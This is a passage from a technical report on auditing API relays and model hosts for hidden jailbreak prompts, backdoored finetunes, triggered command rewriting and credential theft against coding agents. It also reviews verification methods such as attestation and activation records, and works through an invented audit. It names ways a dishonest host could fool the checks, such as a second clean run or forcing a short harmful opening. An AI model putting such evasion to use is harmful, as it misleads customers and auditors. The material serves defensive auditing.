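Four relays with almost the same surplus probably share a supplier or a piece of software, because four separately written jailbreaks would be unlikely to have almost the same length. A shared supplier could still have added a jailbreak for all of them. Asking these relays a few borderline questions would have been an obvious next step, but the study used only harmless requests.

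The test in *KBF* would probably not have caught such a jailbreak, because a model can still pass it when a very long prompt is added. In one trial, the researchers sent the test questions through OpenClaw, a coding agent that adds about 30 kilobytes of instructions, and both models tested still passed.

### Altered commands and stolen credentials

*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of deliberate harm. The study tested 28 paid relays, bought on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted stores, and 400 free ones from public communities. It focused on coding agents, which run commands that the model writes. A relay can replace a command before it reaches the agent, and the agent will run the replacement.

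According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a detailed account of the paper, the researchers connected a coding agent to each relay inside an isolated test environment, gave the agent realistic tasks and ran every command that came back. They counted a relay as malicious only if it had changed a command to run an attacker's code or install an attacker's package. They also exposed planted credentials to the relays and watched whether anyone used them.

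| Behaviour | Paid relays (28) | Free relays (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrote commands maliciously | 1 | 8 |
| Hid the rewriting behind a trigger | 0 | 2 |
| Led to use of a planted Amazon cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Drained a planted cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

One of the 28 paid relays (3.6%) rewrote commands, compared with 2% of the free ones. With so few paid relays tested, their true rate could be anywhere between about 0.1% and 18% (95% confidence interval), so the study can't show whether paid relays are safer.

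Of the two relays with triggers, one behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other altered commands only when the agent ran without asking its user for approval and the project used the Rust or Go programming language. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* points out that a relay with a trigger can pass a short test and start altering commands in a longer session. There may have been other triggers that the researchers' tasks never set off.

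An honest relay can also expose its customers if it buys access from a compromised one. Liu and colleagues set up poorly protected relays as decoys, and other people added them to their own supply chains. Traffic from 440 coding sessions passed through the decoys, and in 401 of those sessions the agent ran commands without asking for approval. The researchers could have altered any of those commands.

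Wu and colleagues, by contrast, confirmed no malicious additions in the 3,332 answers they screened. Their software flagged 91 answers from relays for closer reading, and the researchers judged all of them harmless. The two studies can both be right. If 2% of relays rewrite commands, a sample of 20 relays has a 67% chance of containing none that do. The 20 relays also came from a different part of the market. In addition, the researchers sent separate requests instead of running agent sessions, so a trigger tied to unapproved commands would not have fired.

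The researchers included a dummy tool in their request and found that four relays returned calls to it even though the request had forbidden tool calls. There were 30 such calls, 24 of them from one relay, and none occurred in the second round. The relay might have added them, the upstream model might have ignored the restriction, or something might have gone wrong when the relay converted the answer between formats. An attacker would have little reason to call a dummy tool, so a fault seems more likely than an attack. Even so, a customer's software should refuse to run calls that the request has forbidden.

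Rewriting a command changes the served model's output without jailbreaking or finetuning the model. Liu and colleagues show that some relay operators are willing to harm their customers, which makes hidden jailbreaks and sabotaged models more plausible. But their method would not have found either. Ordinary coding tasks rarely prompt a refusal, so they would not have revealed a jailbreak. A model finetuned to write subtly insecure code would probably have passed, because its commands would not run an attacker's code or install an attacker's packages.

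### Hosts of open-weight models

Zhu and colleagues tested four endpoints at three commercial hosts of open-weight models. They ran their rank-based test and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test many times on everyday prompts, using their own copies of the models as references. The table shows how often each test flagged each endpoint.

| Model and host | Rank-based test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B at Nebius | 96% | 94% |
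| Llama-3.2-3B at Novita | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B at Nebius | 31% | 43% |
| Mistral-7B at HF Inference | 19% | 100% |

The Mistral result under MMD is the false signal mentioned earlier, caused by a missing space at the start of each answer. The missing space shifts every later character, so otherwise identical answers look different when compared position by position. It hardly affected the rank-based test, which measures how surprising the words are.

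Both hosts of Llama were clearly serving something different from the reference copy, but the tests can't show what differed. The hosts may have compressed the model to 4 bits, since the rank-based test often flagged 4-bit copies of it in the laboratory, or they may have used different decoding settings. A hidden prompt would also produce a flag, although an established host has little reason to add a jailbreak.

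The low flag rate for Mistral, 19%, is more informative. In the laboratory, the rank-based test caught crude jailbreaks roughly half the time even when only a tenth of requests were altered. The host is therefore unlikely to have been using a crude jailbreak on much more than a tenth of requests, but the low rate is little evidence about whether it used a subtler prompt.

### What the audits could have missed

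None of the five studies establishes why the answers differed, because the researchers could not see inside the services. Only the rewritten commands and stolen credentials are clear evidence of wrongdoing, because an honest relay operator has no reason to install an attacker's package or use a customer's credentials.

The table gives estimates of how much of a provider's traffic a jailbroken variant could have handled without the study revealing it. The estimates for the relay studies assume that the jailbreak changes refusals but not factual answers or commands.

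| Study | Services tested | What the researchers compared or monitored | Altered share it could have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 resellers | Harmfulness, accuracy, model fingerprints | About 7% for GPT-5-mini at reseller A; possibly all for Gemini-2.5-flash |
| Wu and colleagues | 20 relays | Factual accuracy, added content, tool calls, token counts | All requests |
| *KBF* | 11 platforms | Answers to obscure factual questions | All requests |
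| Liu and colleagues | 428 relays | Commands, use of planted credentials | All requests |
| Zhu and colleagues | 3 hosts | Wording of everyday answers | About a tenth for a crude jailbreak of Mistral-7B; more for a subtle one |

A maliciously finetuned variant would have been about as hard to find. Finetuning usually changes a model's answers to ordinary prompts slightly, so the rank-based test had a reasonable chance of detecting it at the three open-weight hosts. At the relays, a finetuned model that kept its factual knowledge would probably have passed. One that changed its behavior only in response to a trigger could have passed at both the hosts and the relays.

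The audits also provide little evidence of how many providers serve such variants. If one reseller in ten jailbroke every request, a random sample of three resellers would include none of those resellers 73% of the time. Even if Zhang and colleagues had used a perfect test and found no jailbroken variants, the true share of resellers serving them could have been as high as 63% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The three services' nearly identical Gemini results could also mean that they all bought from the same supplier, in which case the study sampled one source instead of three.

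Doubts that one reseller in ten does this rest mainly on the weak financial motive and the complaints customers would probably make. A field audit could test the claim directly at little cost. If Wu and colleagues had also asked the 20 borderline questions described earlier and flagged any relay whose model answered nine or more, they would have caught every relay that used an effective jailbreak on all requests, with almost no false alarms. Finding none among 20 randomly chosen relays would have put the share of such relays below 14%, again at 95% confidence.

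## Proof of what was run: attestation and verified inference

A provider can supply evidence of what it ran: a statement signed by the hardware, data that lets an auditor repeat the computation, or a mathematical proof. Most of these methods were designed to catch providers that cheat to save money, and some fail against a provider that is willing to use extra computation to deceive.

### How attestation works

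A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an isolated part of a computer whose memory the machine's owner can't read or change. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could run a language model in one:

1. An Intel or AMD processor starts a protected virtual machine and measures it, which means computing a hash of the software it loads. The measurement covers the core of the operating system and a start-up program. That program checks the rest of the disk, so a change to the inference software would also show.
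2. The processor sets up an encrypted link to an NVIDIA GPU, which extends the protection to the GPU's memory.
3. The inference program hashes the model's weights and checks that the result matches the hash on record for that model's name.
4. The program creates a pair of cryptographic keys, and the hardware signs a report that ties the public key to the measurement.
5. The client checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the measurement with the value it expects. If both are right, it sends its request over a connection that only the program inside the enclave can decrypt.

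The client can't simply take the expected measurement from the provider, so the inference software has to be open source. Anyone can then build it and compute the measurement, although the weights can stay private. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu et al., 2026) also recommends including a fresh random number in the report so that the provider can't replay an old report.

Attestation avoids the sample-size problem that limits black-box tests, because a client can use the attestation report to identify the software before it answers. The client must check the report on every connection, because a provider can run attested and unattested machines side by side.

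Cai and colleagues measured how much the enclave slows Llama-3-8B on a single H100 GPU. With one request at a time, throughput fell from 117 to 99 tokens per second, a loss of 15.38%. With 64 simultaneous requests, it fell from 971 to 943 tokens per second, a loss of 2.88%, and the first token arrived 11 milliseconds later. The second case is closer to how commercial hosts work. The test doesn't show how much the enclave would slow a large model spread over many GPUs.

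Rechecking the computation inside an enclave has a higher overhead. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) gives a figure of 14–83% for AFTUNE, a system that records what a model computes and rechecks samples of the record in an enclave.

### What the measurement has to cover

A hash of the main weights file exposes any finetune saved in it, even a backdoor that no test question would trigger. But a low-rank adapter is a separate file, so a host that measures only the main file could attach a harmful adapter and still report the right hash. To prevent this, the measurement has to include every adapter, or the measured software has to be unable to load one.

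A hidden prompt, even one that jailbreaks the model, also leaves the hash of the weights unchanged. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, found a harmless example when they compared five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B with their own copy. Two hosts used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explained much of the difference in their answers.

In Cai and colleagues' design, the measurement would expose a prompt stored on the checked disk, but not one that the inference program fetched from outside the enclave while running. Someone therefore has to read the program's source code to confirm that it doesn't fetch prompts this way.

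The enclave could also sign the answer together with a hash of the exact prompt string the model received. The customer would rebuild that string from the published template and its own message, then compare hashes. A provider with a confidential system prompt could show it to an independent inspector and publish only its hash.

For an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and compute the right hash. For a proprietary model, Cai and colleagues propose checking that the same name always comes with the same hash. Like other comparisons of a service with its own past, this check would miss a developer that had served a finetuned variant from the start.

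### Recomputing tokens with a shared seed

An auditor who has the declared model's weights can check a host's answers without an enclave. Token-DiFR, a method from Karvonen and colleagues, works because computers don't choose tokens truly at random. Common inference software uses a starting value, called a seed, to generate a random number for each possible token. It multiplies that number by the temperature, adds the result to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total. If the host and the auditor use the same seed, they should nearly always pick the same token.

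Suppose the declared model refuses a borderline question nine times in ten, and it starts refusals with "I" (as in "I can't help") and answers with "Sure". Its score for "I" is then 2.2 higher than its score for "Sure". At temperature 1, one seed might add 0.5 to "I" and 1.1 to "Sure". "I" is still 1.6 higher, so an honest host refuses. Another seed might add −0.3 to "I" and 2.4 to "Sure", which puts "Sure" 0.5 higher, so an honest host answers. An auditor who knows the seed can therefore predict which questions the host should answer, as well as how many.

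A shared seed makes it much easier to detect a provider that alters a small fraction of requests. Suppose a provider jailbreaks 1% of requests and the jailbroken variant always answers. An auditor who only counts answers needs about 12,500 borderline questions to detect this with 95% power. With a shared seed, each jailbroken request has a 90% chance of producing an answer where the declared model would have refused with the same seed. If rounding never changed a token, about 330 questions would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one such answer.

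Rounding occasionally changes a token because different GPUs add numbers in different orders. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched, and when two tokens differed, the gap between their totals was usually small. The auditor averages these gaps over many tokens and flags the host if the average is larger than hardware differences alone would produce.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. Detecting lower precision in the model's working memory took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. They also simulated a fault in which, for 1% of tokens, the software ignored the model's scores and chose at random between the two most likely options. A version of the test that uses only the largest gaps detected this fault perfectly with 10,000 tokens. The method adds nothing to the host's costs, and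 the auditor runs each answer through the model once instead of generating 100 reference answers per prompt.

The study did not deliberately test hidden prompts or finetuned weights. Both should raise the score, because the auditor recomputes every token from the visible prompt and the original weights. The two hosts with the older system prompt did get high scores. A legitimate prompt that the auditor doesn't know about would also raise the score.

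The host has to disclose how its software picks tokens and let customers set the seed. Without that cooperation, the auditor can still test at temperature zero, where the seed doesn't matter. But a dishonest host could serve the genuine model at temperature zero and the altered one at every other setting. Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject. Verifying output generated this way would require the host to record how it chose each token.

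### Records of the model's activations

The host can instead send a compact record of the model's activations with each answer. *TOPLOC*, by Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), records the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer once every 32 tokens. The host stores them as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes. The auditor runs the prompt and answer through its own copy of the model and compares the resulting values with the host's record. Large values are the least sensitive to rounding, so honest hosts with different GPUs still pass.

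Ong and colleagues tested altered system prompts on three models. One prompt told the model to advertise a vitamin supplement, another told it to avoid discussing homelessness and poverty, and the third, only a few words long, told it always to praise tacos. The test counts how many of the 128 values differ in size by about a factor of two or more, and flags the host if the count exceeds 38. In honest runs the count never exceeded 28. The lowest counts under the three altered prompts were 95, 74 and 67, so the test flagged every altered answer. It also distinguished all four models they tried. They warn that smaller changes to a prompt and slight finetunes would be much harder to detect, and they did not test either.

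The method adds little overhead. For Llama-2-13B, making the record took 0.26 milliseconds per token, and checking it took 81 milliseconds. The auditor needs the weights and enough GPU memory to run the model, which *TensorCommitments* (2026) treats as the method's main drawback. Activation-DiFR, a similar method from Karvonen and colleagues, compresses the activations differently and detects 4-bit weights from as few as two tokens.

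Both methods have a weakness that matters more for jailbreaks than for cost-cutting. The record shows that the declared model produces these activations when given this prompt and answer but, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the model generated the answer from that prompt. A host could generate an answer with a hidden jailbreak, then run the customer's original prompt and the finished answer through the unaltered model. If the host sent the activations from that second run, the auditor would find a perfect match.

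The second run largely defeats the purpose of substituting a cheaper model, but it requires little extra computing from a jailbreaking host, because processing a finished answer takes much less computing than generating one. *TOPLOC* would therefore detect a prompt added by mistake or by an intruder who didn't know about the check, but not one added by a host that set out to deceive the auditor. Token-DiFR doesn't have this weakness, because it checks the choice of each token.

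*SVIP*, by Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), lets the customer check which model the host used without running the model themselves. A platform trains a small network that recognises the declared model's activations, and gives each customer a secret number. For each prompt, the host returns about 4 kilobytes of processed activations, which the customer checks against a label computed from the prompt and the secret. If the label did not depend on the secret, a host could forge data that passes the check 99.9% of the time without running any language model.

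In the main experiments, the check wrongly failed honest hosts on 3% to 4.4% of prompts and wrongly passed dishonest ones on less than 3%. On unfamiliar kinds of prompt, the rate of wrongly failing honest hosts rose to 16% for one model. At either rate, a few dozen prompts are enough to distinguish an honest host from one that substitutes another model every time. The check takes less than 0.01 seconds.

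Sun and colleagues tested only substitution by smaller models, not by jailbroken or finetuned variants. *SVIP* is also easier to evade than *TOPLOC*, because it checks only how the model processed the prompt. A host could produce the right activations from the visible prompt and then generate the answer with a hidden jailbreak or different weights.

*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* describes a method intended to prevent hosts from serving one model while answering checks with another. The host has to commit to a record of the computation before the auditor's query arrives, so it can't choose its evidence afterwards. A host could presumably still evade this by using the second-run trick on every request.

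### Zero-knowledge proofs

Proprietary developers won't give auditors their weights, but a zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that an answer came from a particular computation without revealing the data used in it. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without disclosing them, and then attaches a proof to each answer. Anyone can check the proof without trusting the provider or a chip maker.

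Proofs of inference are slow to generate. According to Sun and colleagues, a system called zkLLM takes 803 seconds to prove one computation with Llama-2-13B and about four seconds to check the proof. At one proof per token, a 2,000-token answer would take nearly 19 days. Newer systems are much faster. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites a per-GPU proving time for FlashProve of 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs to read the same text. That is still far too slow to prove every request, but perhaps fast enough for an occasional audit.

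Most of these systems also prove the computation of a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. Real servers use floating-point numbers, so the answer an honest provider serves may differ from the one it can prove. Song's own design checks random samples of the real computation instead. A proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU.

Song's commitment covers hidden prompts as well as weights, so a provider that later added a jailbreak could not produce a valid proof with the old commitment. But the prompts stay secret, so customers could not tell whether the original commitment already included a jailbreak. If it did, the provider's proofs would still be valid, because they only show that the configuration has not changed. An independent auditor would have to read the prompts before customers could rely on the proofs.

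The design also tolerates some tampering. At the default settings, its guarantee applies only if at least half of an answer's tokens break the declared rule for choosing tokens, or if at least half of some part of the computation is wrong. This threshold suits catching providers who cut costs, but jailbreaking a model with shallow safety training may take only the first few tokens. A provider could force a 200-token answer to begin with ten tokens that agree to a harmful request, then let the genuine model continue. The forced opening is only 5% of the answer, so the guarantee would not apply. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% would still not cover this case, and a proof would take about 6.6 times as much work.

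### Changes made by a relay

When a relay forwards requests to a developer's own API, the customer may trust the developer and suspect only the relay. In that case, the developer could sign each response. Wu and colleagues describe proposals in which the signature covers details of how the developer ran the request, and related proposals that tie the response to the request and record any later changes to the output.

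A signature that covers the request, the model's name and the answer lets the customer detect tampering by a relay. If the relay adds a jailbreak, the signed request will differ from the one the customer sent. If it swaps the model, the signed name will differ from the declared one. If it rewrites a command in the answer, the signature will be invalid. Routine format conversion would also invalidate the signature, so a record of permitted changes is useful.

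Song objects that a signed receipt is a statement by the party under suspicion. That is true when the suspect is the developer, which can sign an answer from a jailbroken model as easily as any other, but not when the suspect is a relay that can't forge the developer's signature. Signatures only help if developers offer them, and developers have little reason to do so for customers they have excluded from their service.

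A sealed router needs no help from the developer. In the AEGIS system of Xie and colleagues, the part of the relay that processes text runs inside an enclave, while the operator's ordinary server handles accounts and billing. A small program on the customer's computer checks the enclave's measurement before sending any text. The enclave forwards requests and answers unchanged and can contact only the addresses written into the measured software. The operator sees token counts and timings but can't read or edit the conversation.

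The researchers tried four attacks: rewriting commands, swapping software packages, doing either of these only after a trigger, and stealing credentials. All four worked against an ordinary relay and failed against AEGIS, which added about six milliseconds per request. The trusted code is 851 lines long, short enough for customers to have it checked. When the researchers planted ten faults in it, one commercial coding agent found eight and another found all ten.

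AEGIS assumes that the developer is honest, so it does not protect against a jailbreak or finetune on the developer's side. The operator also still chooses which of its accounts handles a request.

Attested gateways to language models already exist, but Xie and colleagues criticise them for attesting larger services that may transform the text, and for letting customers verify the enclave only after sending their text. Relays that profit from diluting models would lose money by adopting any such system, so its main use is probably to let honest relays prove their honesty and let companies refuse to buy from the rest.

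The table summarises what each method would catch. Entries with "presumably" are inferences, not test results.

| Method | Hidden jailbreak prompt at the host | Finetuned weights | Change made by a relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation of the main weights only | No | Yes, unless the change is in an adapter | Yes, if the client's connection ends in the enclave |
| Attestation that also covers adapters and the final prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |
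| Token-DiFR | Presumably | Presumably | Presumably, for open-weight models |
| TOPLOC | All three test prompts, but a deliberate host can evade it | Not tested; slight finetunes are hard | Presumably, unless the relay can recompute the record |
| SVIP | Not tested; easy to evade | Not tested; easy to evade | Not edits to the answer |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes, if the prompt differs from the committed one | Yes, if they differ from the committed ones | Yes, if the proof covers the request and answer |
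| Signed response | No, if the signer added it | No | Yes |
| Sealed router | No | No | Yes |

### Trust in the hardware

As Song points out, a customer who trusts the chip maker instead of the provider relies on the maker's master keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to leaks. The scheme also works only on particular GPUs, not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. The customer is still better off in most cases, because a chip maker has no obvious interest in helping one reseller jailbreak a model, and a provider that wanted to cheat would need the maker's help or a way to break the chip.

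Xie and colleagues note that enclaves can leak their contents through physical attacks and side channels, such as traces that a computation leaves in shared parts of the processor, and they exclude these attacks from their guarantees. This exclusion matters when the suspect is the host, which has physical access to the machines. A host that extracted the key that signs attestation reports could certify any model. An employee who can only edit a prompt, or an intruder working remotely, would find this much harder. Attestation therefore protects better against insiders and intruders than against a host with the money and skill to attack its own hardware.

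### A faithful copy of an unsafe model

All these methods compare what the provider ran with a reference, but none tests whether the reference is safe. Xie and colleagues note that attestation proves which code is running but not that the code is harmless, so somebody has to read it. That is practical for 851 lines of code, but nobody can read billions of weights in the same way, and a backdoor in them could go undetected however much the model is tested.

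A company might finetune a model for customer service, weaken its refusals without noticing, and publish the new model's hash. Every later check against that hash would pass. To catch this, safety testers would have to examine the model with that hash and publish what they found. Attestation would then let customers confirm that the model answering them is the one the testers examined.

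## From a failed test to a finding

When a host fails a test, the auditor has to rule out chance, legitimate configurations and more ordinary faults before reporting an altered variant. The audit below is invented, including the host and every result, but it uses the kinds of test researchers have developed.

### Declarations and rules

Larkfield, the invented host, sells access to an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. A tutoring company uses the service and wants to know whether Larkfield serves the declared model.

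The company's auditor starts by recording what Larkfield has declared. On its model page, Larkfield states that it serves the developer's unmodified weights in 8 bits and adds no system prompt. The page doesn't mention filters, so the auditor asks customer support, as any customer might, and is told there are none. The auditor saves dated copies of the page, the terms of service and the reply, in case Larkfield changes its claims later.

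The auditor then lists eight permitted configurations: 16-bit or 8-bit weights, with or without a common penalty on repeated words, and with or without the developer's recommended default system prompt. The list leaves out 4-bit weights because Larkfield promises 8-bit.

The auditor also chooses the prompts, the scoring and the rule for flagging the host before sending any requests, because changing them afterwards makes it easy to find a better-looking result. When Wu and colleagues compared cheap relays with more expensive ones, their main test gave a p-value of 0.07. After seeing that result, they added a stricter way of counting, which gave 0.02. They warn readers not to treat the second result as stronger evidence.

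The auditor should also try the procedure on services known to be honest. *API-TAIL* accepts a test only if it flags each honest endpoint in at most 10% of audits, and this holds in at least 16 of 20 fresh calibrations. An auditor with one suspect can run a smaller check on a rented server that runs the genuine 8-bit model and on another host of the same model. If both fail, the reference is probably wrong.

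### The first round

The auditor uses three accounts. The company's own account (A) and a new one (B) connect from Europe, and a colleague's account (C) connects from North America. Each account sends 200 everyday prompts and 100 requests for the refusal comparison, spread over many sessions. Half of the requests are harmful, and the other half only sound harmful.

For the everyday prompts, the auditor simulates 2,000 honest audits under each of the eight permitted configurations and calculates the share of those audits with a result at least as extreme as Larkfield's. Because the null hypothesis is composite, the p-value is the largest of the eight shares.

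For the refusals, the auditor compares Larkfield with the reference model request by request, again keeping the largest p-value. Two people label the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Wu and colleagues also hid an AI judge's labels from their reviewers so that the reviewers couldn't defer to the judge.

| Source of answers | Everyday prompts: p-value | Harmful requests refused (of 50) | Harmless requests refused (of 50) | Refusals: p-value |
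|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | – | 47 | 11 | – |
| Account A, Europe | 0.21 | 31 | 7 | 0.00002 |
| Account B, Europe | 0.04 | 34 | 8 | 0.0002 |
| Account C, North America | 0.48 | 46 | 10 | 0.36 |

On account A, for example, Larkfield answered 22 requests that the reference model refused, and refused two that the reference model answered.

### Correcting for several tests

With six independent tests at the 5% level, an honest host has a 26% chance of failing at least one. Holm's correction, which *API-TAIL* uses for its comparisons between methods, keeps that chance to at most 5%. The auditor compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6 (0.0083), the next with 0.05/5 (0.01), and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its limit. The refusal results for accounts A and B count as failures. The next p-value, 0.04 for everyday prompts on account B, exceeds its limit of 0.0125, so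 that result doesn't count as a failure, although it would if it were the only test.

Wu and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false flags among all flags. It suits a survey of many relays, where a few false flags are tolerable, better than a case against one named host. The auditor also has to decide in advance which tests to correct together. For one relay's GPT-6 Astra result, the flag depended on that choice: the corrected p-value was 0.041 within the relay's own batch but 0.089 when the researchers corrected 35 results together.

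### The second round

The auditor's rule requires the same test to fail on the same account in two rounds, two weeks apart. On day 15, the reference model refuses 59 of the 100 requests. Larkfield refuses 36 on account A, 40 on account B and 57 on account C. The drops on accounts A and B are again significant after Holm's correction.

If the two rounds were independent, an honest host would fail both at most 0.25% of the time. But repeating the test only protects against chance failures. An honest host could still fail both rounds if it runs a legitimate configuration missing from the auditor's list.

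The rule also has a drawback, because it would dismiss a jailbreak that lasted one day. An auditor who sees a large difference that later disappears should keep the record and report the difference with the date it was seen.

### Narrowing down the cause

When a difference persists, its pattern suggests what to check next. Each pattern below still fits several explanations, some of them innocent.

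| Pattern | Explanations that remain | Next observation |
|---|---|---|
| All answers shift, refusals hold | Decoding settings, lower precision or a default system prompt; less often, finetuning that leaves refusals intact | Check whether the host obeys the requested temperature, count input tokens, and try to reproduce the shift with a local 4-bit copy. If nothing fits, ask open-ended questions and review some code for planted flaws |
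| All answers shift, refusals fall | Hidden instructions, broad finetuning or another model | Ask obscure factual questions and see which of several equivalent tools the model picks. Large changes in both suggest another model. If neither changes much, extra input tokens suggest hidden instructions rather than finetuning |
| Only refusals fall | A targeted change to the weights, a missing external filter, or a switch to another model after a refusal | Compare with a reference that has no filter, then compare everyday answers with those of known edited copies |
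| Only one topic changes | Targeted instructions or targeted training | Compare input-token counts on and off the topic. If they show nothing, add a customer prompt that asks for neutral answers, which would presumably counter an instruction more easily than training |

The factual questions come from *KBF*. The tool choices come from Wang and colleagues, whose test detected the difference in all 630 pairs of model versions they tried. Both methods still work under most added prompts, so they help to distinguish a hidden prompt from a different model.

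For an open-weight model, the auditor can calculate the correct input-token count with the model's public tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. But the host could falsify the count it reports, so a matching count doesn't rule out a hidden prompt.

Clues in the answers can also mislead. Wu and colleagues included an instruction not to search the web in their own requests. When an answer from one relay's Claude Opus 5 mentioned that instruction, it looked like a leaked hidden prompt. The relay that seemed to wrap requests in a coding assistant's instructions gave less accurate answers whichever questions the researchers used and however they scored refusals. Even a difference that persists through every check may therefore come from a wrapper.

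Rescoring the answers without refusals can show whether anything besides the refusal rate has changed. A third relay's answers differed significantly from the official model's when refusals counted as wrong answers, but not when the researchers left refusals out.

### The cause at Larkfield

Larkfield's answers to everyday prompts pass the test, but it refuses less often than the reference, and only when queried from Europe. A missing filter can't explain this, because the reference is a local copy that has no filter either. The remaining explanations are a change to the weights or a switch to an unrestricted model whenever the declared one refuses.

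The auditor also needs to know whether Larkfield treats accounts or locations differently, so on day 17 accounts A and C swap locations. Account A, now in North America, gets 57 refusals in 100 requests, and account C, now in Europe, gets 39. The difference therefore depends on location, and probably on which servers answer, which makes it less likely that Larkfield is targeting the tutoring company.

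Next, the auditor downloads three copies of the model that other people have published with the refusals removed. After a failed test, Miao and colleagues similarly look for the candidate model that best explains the answers. Such a search always produces a best match, even if the right model isn't among the candidates. The auditor therefore picks the copy that best matches the answers from day 1 and checks it against the answers from day 15.

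The check computes how probable each everyday answer is under the original model and under the edited copy. Suppose the two models differ by 0.05 nats per token on average, which is within the range Young measured for such edits. Over a 300-token answer, this adds up to 15 nats, so a typical answer from the edited copy is about three million times more probable under that copy than under the original.

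The everyday test missed this because it only checks whether the answers are unusually surprising for the original model, without comparing that model to a specific alternative. The surprisal of a 300-token answer varies by about 16 nats by chance alone, and comparing two models on the same answer cancels most of that variation.

Of the 400 everyday answers that accounts A and B received on day 15, 131 (33%) are more probable under the edited copy, compared with only one of account C's 200. Everyday prompts rarely cause refusals, so this rules out a switch to the edited copy after refusals. The 33% share also agrees with the first round, in which refusals from Europe fell by 28% to 34%, as expected if a copy that refuses almost nothing handled about a third of the requests.

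### What the auditor may write

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of claim. They report "measured divergence" when an endpoint behaves differently from the official one, whatever the cause. They report "evidence of substitution" only when the answers match a specific other model. They report a "deceptive model claim" when a seller offers one model commercially and the evidence matches another. None of these claims establishes what the seller intended.

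These definitions need a small change to cover altered copies of the declared model. A jailbroken or finetuned copy usually matches the declared model's fingerprint, so an auditor who reports only matches with a different model would miss it. The auditor can instead report a match with a specific altered copy, provided that this copy explains the answers better than every permitted configuration does.

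| Claim | What the auditor may write about Larkfield |
|---|---|
| Measured divergence | From Europe, the service refused 36 to 42 of 100 test requests over two rounds. The declared model refused 58 or 59. |
| Evidence of alteration | About a third of everyday answers from Europe match a published copy with its refusals removed better than they match the declared model. |
| Deceptive claim | Larkfield sold this service as the developer's unmodified model. |
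| Intent (not supported) | Larkfield deliberately removed the safeguards. |

If the auditor had found only the fall in refusals, the report would have to stop at the first row. The report should also include the results for account C, the list of permitted configurations and the false-alarm rates, so that readers can judge the evidence.

Wu and colleagues label large, statistically significant differences "confirmed behavioral inconsistency". They explain that "confirmed" refers to the size of the difference, not to independent proof of substitution, but a reader who sees only the label could easily take it for proof. Stating the two refusal counts in a plain sentence is safer.

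A pass needs equally careful wording. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a lack of evidence of substitution, not as proof that the model is authentic.

### Asking the host first

A host can often explain a result that an outsider can't. It may have documented a system prompt on a page that the auditor missed, and it can inspect its own servers. But a host that learns of an audit can block the auditor's accounts or restore the genuine model before the auditor has enough evidence.

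Zhang and colleagues didn't contact the resellers they studied, because contact could have changed the services' behavior or availability. They did inform the official developers and began notifying researchers whose papers were affected, framing the notices as alerts about where the data came from, not as accusations. Wu and colleagues didn't name the relays they studied in print, but kept the names privately for confidential checks.

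Not contacting the seller makes sense for a study of resellers without a known owner, especially if it names nobody, but is harder to justify before publicly accusing an established company. It is probably best to finish both rounds and the diagnosis, and archive every answer with its date, before contacting the seller. If customers are in immediate danger, for example because a relay is rewriting commands, the auditor should warn them at once and accept the loss of evidence.

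The question should be neutral. The auditor sends Larkfield the identifiers of 20 requests and asks which weights file, system prompt and filters handled them. On day 24, Larkfield replies that one of its three European servers had loaded an edited copy with a similar file name, and that it has replaced the file. On day 36, the service refuses 57 requests on account A and 58 on account B, and only one of the two accounts' 400 everyday answers matches the edited copy.

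The retest shows that Larkfield fixed the problem, but not that the problem was an accident. A host that had deliberately installed the edited copy could have sent the same reply and made the same repair. The report can quote the explanation as Larkfield's, and the tutoring company can ask for attestation in future.

### When to leave and when to accuse

The tutoring company can protect its pupils before day 36. Suppose that leaving an honest host would cost it $500, while staying with one that serves an altered variant would cost it $20,000. Leaving is worthwhile if the probability of an altered variant is above 500/20,500, or 2.4%. A public accusation requires much more certainty. If a false accusation does 19 times as much harm as a true one does good, the probability has to exceed 95%.

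A p-value is not this probability. Suppose one host in 100 serves an altered variant, and a round of tests has a 5% false-alarm rate and 95% power. A host that fails one round then has a 16% chance of serving an altered variant. After two independent failures, the chance is 78%. One failure is therefore enough reason to leave, but even two don't justify an accusation, and the auditor needs more specific evidence such as the match with the edited copy. (Larkfield's p-values were far below 5%, so the evidence against it was stronger than these figures suggest.)

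Zhang and colleagues recommend a similarly low bar for leaving. Their protocol has four stages:

- Send at least 24 fingerprint questions.
- Compare the answers statistically with the official model's.
- Run at least three sessions on a benchmark, and check whether accuracy or response time varies too much between them.
- Check that the seller is a registered company.

Users should avoid a service that fails any stage. At the false-alarm rates measured for the first two stages, about 7.5% of honest services would fail at least one of them if the errors were independent. A researcher who can buy from the official developer loses little by accepting that error rate, but a newspaper that named every failing service would soon defame an honest one.

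### US consumer-protection law

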